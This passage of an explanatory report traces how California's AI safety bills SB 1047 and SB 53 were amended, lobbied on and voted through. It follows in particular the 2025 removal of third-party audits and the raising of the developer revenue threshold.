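Wiener was open about making concessions to industry. He said the amendments "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). He also said they built on earlier changes for open-source developers. Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test* likewise describes the amendments as "designed to calm industry critics".

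As his headline suggests, Zeff thought the amendments weakened the bill by reducing the state's power over AI companies. The Deep View's *California's controversial SB 1047 gets watered down* agrees. Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, argued that the new limit on penalties still protected the public and answered worries about "premature enforcement".

Zeff was right about enforcement. Developers could no longer be fined for breaking the bill's rules unless the violation caused harm or imminent danger. The bill also no longer created the one office dedicated to reviewing developers' certificates and updating the rules, though that office could not have brought cases itself. But the bill still imposed substantial duties. On 26 August, four days after the floor amendments, Fortune reported that developers would still need a way to shut a model down, a written safety plan and a yearly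 outside audit. They would also have to publish their protocols, which the July text had required them only to send to the Division, so journalists and researchers could check them.

Calling the bill "workable" implied that the companies could now accept it, but not all of them agreed. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", as quoted by TechYes. This was more cautious than the support Anthropic had promised in July if it got everything it asked for. Amodei wrote a day before the floor amendments, so he was judging the bill largely as it had left Wicks's committee.

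OpenAI opposed the bill the same week, in a letter to Senator Scott Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Wiener's office replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". Wiener took this as a sign that OpenAI found the main requirements reasonable. But OpenAI may equally have objected to California regulating the subject at all, in which case no amendment to the details would have changed its mind. In September, the venture capitalists, who had also opposed the July text, asked Newsom to veto the bill.

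The full Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. FastDemocracy gives the vote as 48–16, while Senator Scott Wiener's office gave it as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Wicks voted for the bill. She had not said what she thought of its merits at the committee hearing, and no statement explaining her vote has surfaced.

The Senate had to vote again because the Assembly had amended the bill. On 29 August, the Senate accepted the amendments 30–9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, when it still included the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty.

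## SB 53 in both committees, May to September 2025

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced a working group of experts to advise on rules for the most powerful AI models. Wiener introduced SB 53, at first a modest bill, in January 2025, while the group was still working. The version that reached Caballero's committee in April had two main parts, both of which had also been in SB 1047. A consortium would plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster. People who reported "critical risks" from AI models would have legal protection and an anonymous way to raise concerns, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

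### A unanimous vote in Caballero's committee

The Judiciary Committee, where Caballero also had a seat, approved the bill 13–0 and recommended it for the consent calendar, a list of bills that pass without debate. The Senate Appropriations Committee instead voted 6–0 on 21 April to put it on the suspense file, so it must have met the Senate's cost threshold. The consortium was probably the main expense. In August the Government Operations Agency estimated its cost at $2.5 million.

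On 23 May, Caballero's committee passed the bill with amendments. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2025), a list of that day's results, gives only the words "Do pass as amended", without describing the changes or identifying who proposed them. Both main parts of the bill survived. The vote was 6–0, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists Caballero and the Republican Kelly Seyarto among the ayes. The other Republican, Megan Dahle, did not vote. Five days later the full Senate passed the bill 37–0, with Caballero again voting aye.

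### How the audits got into the bill

The working group published its report in June, and on 8 July Wiener rewrote the bill based on its recommendations. SB 53 would now apply to "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. They would have to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report serious safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. The protocol would have to explain whether and how the developer managed catastrophic risks, but the state would not set standards for it.

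The new text did not require audits. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, took up the bill on 16 July, and its staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called this a gap. The analysis pointed out that the working group had recommended independent assessment of AI risks, and that a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act, required audits. It argued that the public should not rely on developers to assess themselves, just as a teacher would not let students grade their own exams.

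The main objection was that there were few qualified auditors. Commenters on the working group's draft had also complained that the field lacked standards and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. Staff responded by delaying the requirement until 2030, which they expected to give the market time to grow.

From then on, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and whether any part of it was too vague to judge compliance. The developer would have had to give the auditor any materials reasonably needed for the audit and keep the full report for five years. The Attorney General would have received only a high-level summary. An auditor who broke the rules could have been fined up to $10,000.

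The audits would have been a limited check because the auditor would not have judged whether a developer's protocol was any good. A developer with a weak but clearly written protocol could have passed every year. But the audits would have given the state regular outside evidence of whether companies kept their promises.

The privacy committee also added a revenue test. To count as large, a developer would need more than $100 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, as well as a model above the computing threshold. Staff took the figure from a transparency framework that Anthropic had published nine days earlier, and wrote that the test would spare smaller startups.

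Staff called these changes "committee amendments" and wrote that Wiener had agreed to them. Wiener later described them as "jointly agreed upon". The committee passed the bill 10–0. Wicks, who was also a member, did not vote.

### The cost estimate and the lobbying

Wicks's own committee placed the bill on its suspense file on 20 August. The staff analysis, the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gave two main costs:

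- The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. It wanted eight staff and outside consultants to handle incident reports, publish annual summaries and enforce the law.
- The Government Operations Agency expected to spend $2.5 million on the CalCompute consortium, mostly on contract workers because the deadline was short.

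Staff also expected costs for the University of California if it hosted CalCompute, for the Labor Commissioner, who might have to enforce the whistleblower rules, and for the courts. They could not estimate the totals. They described the audits but gave no separate cost for them.

Supporters had written to Wicks on 7 August. Their letter, Encode's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), backed the bill as amended in July, a version that included the audits. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had both sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53 with Secure AI Project.

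The sponsors made their fullest argument for the bill before the audits, in a letter that the privacy committee's staff quoted in July. Secure AI Project and its allies argued that SB 53 followed the working group on published protocols, reports on new models, incident reporting and whistleblowers. They called the bill's requirements "minimal" compared with what large companies already did voluntarily.

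The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, led the opposition, and the Business Software Alliance also opposed the bill. The Chamber of Progress argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that developers would have to plan for speculative harms. It also criticized a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", as quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis. SB 53 had no such threshold by then. The $100 million in its July text referred to a company's annual revenue, whereas SB 1047 had used the same figure for the cost of training a model.

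### The decision of 29 August

According to the CalMatters transcript, Wicks announced that SB 53 would pass "as amended to strike the third party audit requirement" and to raise the threshold from $100 million to $500 million. She gave no reason for either change. The privacy committee had added both provisions six weeks earlier.

The higher threshold exempted companies that had trained a model above the computing limit and had annual revenue between $100 million and $500 million. Those with revenue below $100 million were already exempt. Wicks did not name any of the newly exempt companies, and there were probably few. Wiener said in a statement on the bill that training the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which a company with less than $500 million in revenue would usually need investors to pay for. The change therefore mainly helped well-funded AI companies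 with modest sales.

Wicks also announced that the bill was "out with Republicans not voting", but the official count was 11–1. According to the roll call in the California Legislature's floor analysis, eleven Democrats, including Wicks, voted aye. Three of the four Republicans, Kate Sanchez, Diane Dixon and Tri Ta, did not vote, and the fourth, David Tangipa, voted no. Tangipa most likely recorded his vote after Wicks announced the result, as the committee's rules allow.

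The three abstentions are weak evidence of what the members thought of SB 53 itself. Dixon and Sanchez had voted for it in the Judiciary Committee on 1 July, and Dixon had voted for it again on 16 July. On the day of the abstentions, almost every bill that Wicks announced with Republicans not voting had just been amended, and the new text was not yet public. The three members may have been unwilling to vote for wording they had not seen.

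### Who asked for the changes

More than 40 bills on the Assembly Appropriations Committee's result sheet carry the label "author's amendments", but SB 53 does not. Seven of Wiener's bills passed with amendments that day, and four of those had the label.

This suggests that someone other than Wiener proposed the changes to SB 53, but it is weak evidence. One of his other unlabelled bills, SB 63 on a transit tax, passed "as amended to add an urgency clause". An urgency clause lets a law take effect immediately, which an author would often want. The missing label also doesn't show that Wiener objected.

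Bauer-Kahan's staff came closest to giving an official explanation. On 11 September, they wrote in a second analysis, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Their list of thirteen changes began with the removal of the audits and the higher threshold. They did not say which opponents had asked for which changes, or who had agreed to them.

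The explanation fits the audits fairly well. Industry had doubts about AI auditing in general. In September, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association wrote that they appreciated improvements "over the last several weeks", and their remaining objections did not include the audits. But their letter also followed a much larger set of amendments on 5 September, so they may have been thanking Wiener mainly for those.

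It fits the threshold poorly, at least for those three groups. In the same letter, they argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They complained that the $500 million test left out small companies with dangerous models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of what such a company could build. They also quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics. Raising the figure made this problem worse. The request may have come from companies that stood to gain, from another trade group, or from someone in government who wanted to protect startups.

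Wiener defended the $500 million revenue threshold but did not say where it came from. At the privacy committee's hearing on 11 September, Dixon worried that dangerous developers below it would be "under the radar". Wiener answered that he did not want to give startups the same obligations as "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He had opened the hearing by listing the recent changes to the bill but left out the removal of the audits.

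### Whether the changes saved the state money

Budget savings do not explain why the audits were removed. Developers would have hired the auditors, and the audits would not have started until 2030. The Attorney General would have received a short summary from each auditor, included the results in an annual report that was already due, and occasionally taken an auditor to court. With only a handful of large developers, this work would hardly have affected a budget of $2 million a year.

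The higher threshold could have saved slightly more money, since fewer companies would have had to report incidents and fewer could have broken the law. But the Department of Justice would still have needed a reporting system and staff to run it.

The 2 September floor analysis of the amended bill repeats the earlier cost estimates, including the eight staff. Staff probably copied the figures, so they are weak evidence that the amendments saved nothing. The analysis's opening summary even mentions customer checks by operators of computing clusters, which were part of SB 1047. A week later, the Senate's analysts also repeated the August estimates, although the bill had by then moved incident reporting to a different agency.

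The committee's decisions on other bills that day are a better test. It removed a requirement in SB 541 that the Energy Commission develop a strategy, and it stopped SB 69, which concerned an AI programme at the Department of Justice. Both decisions removed work that the bills would have given state agencies. In SB 53, the committee left the two largest expenses unchanged: the Department of Justice's new duties and the CalCompute consortium. The consortium already depended on the Legislature funding it.

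### The floor amendments of 5 September

A week after the suspense hearing, the Assembly amended SB 53 again on the floor, with no formal role for Wicks's committee. Wiener said he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode said this final round of amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and others.

The 2 September text of SB 53 already had the new $500 million threshold and no audits, so neither change can be credited to those negotiations. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a second floor analysis, lists both under "recent amendments", together with everything that changed on 5 September. The table shows what changed at each step.

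| Provision | After the July amendments | After the 29 August decision | After the floor amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | None |
| Revenue threshold for the full set of duties | $100 million | $500 million | $500 million, including affiliates |
| Companies above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold | No duties | No duties | Short transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections |
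| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Only the Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The floor amendments partly reversed the effect of the higher threshold. For a week, a company with a very large model and $400 million in revenue would have had no duties under the bill. After 5 September, the bill would have classed it as a "frontier developer" and required it to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. It still would not have had to publish a safety framework (the new name for the protocol). The bill's fines applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

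The amendments also made the $500 million figure harder to change. Under the earlier text, the Attorney General could have revised the definition starting in 2027. Under the amended text, the Department of Technology could only recommend a revision to the Legislature.

In most other respects the floor amendments favoured developers. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Companies would send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, instead of publishing their assessments. Contractors also lost their whistleblower protections by September. Bauer-Kahan's staff pointed out that this left outside auditors and people hired to test models unprotected, so the bill had become weaker on independent scrutiny in a second way.

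The governor's administration may still have influenced the August changes. Wiener said the talks began after the bill went through committee, apparently meaning the privacy committee in July, so they could have started before Wicks's hearing. Neither he nor Billen said whether the administration had asked for the audits to be removed.

These amendments saved some state money, or at least moved the costs, but the total was probably no lower than before. According to the second floor analysis, the Department of Justice might need only hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for enforcement, but the Office of Emergency Services could need millions, and the Department of Technology could need hundreds of thousands for its recommendations.

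Because the floor amendments were extensive, the Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee. The committee passed it 12–1 on 11 September, and this time Wicks voted aye. Bauer-Kahan praised the whistleblower protections and CalCompute but did not mention the audits her committee had added.

### Anthropic's endorsement and the signed law

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 between 5 and 11 September, after the audits had been removed from the bill. Its letter of support mentions the confidential summaries of internal risks, which were added on 5 September, and its lobbyist spoke in favour at the hearing on 11 September. The letter praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and approved of its lighter treatment of smaller companies, but did not mention audits. The timing shows that Anthropic accepted the bill without audits, but not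 that it had wanted them removed. The $100 million threshold that Wicks's committee raised had been Anthropic's own figure.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows no further amendments. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

Both changes from Wicks's committee therefore became law. The law has no audit requirement, and only developers above the $500 million threshold must publish a safety framework. Those developers must describe how they use outside experts to assess catastrophic risks, and their reports on new models must explain how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company can comply by disclosing that it used none.

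A large developer must still follow its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a fine if it does not. Without audits, the state will have to learn of violations from whistleblowers, incident reports or the company's own publications. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations cover only how the law defines the models and developers it applies to. Restoring the audits would take a new bill, which would go through both suspense files if it gave a state agency enough new work.
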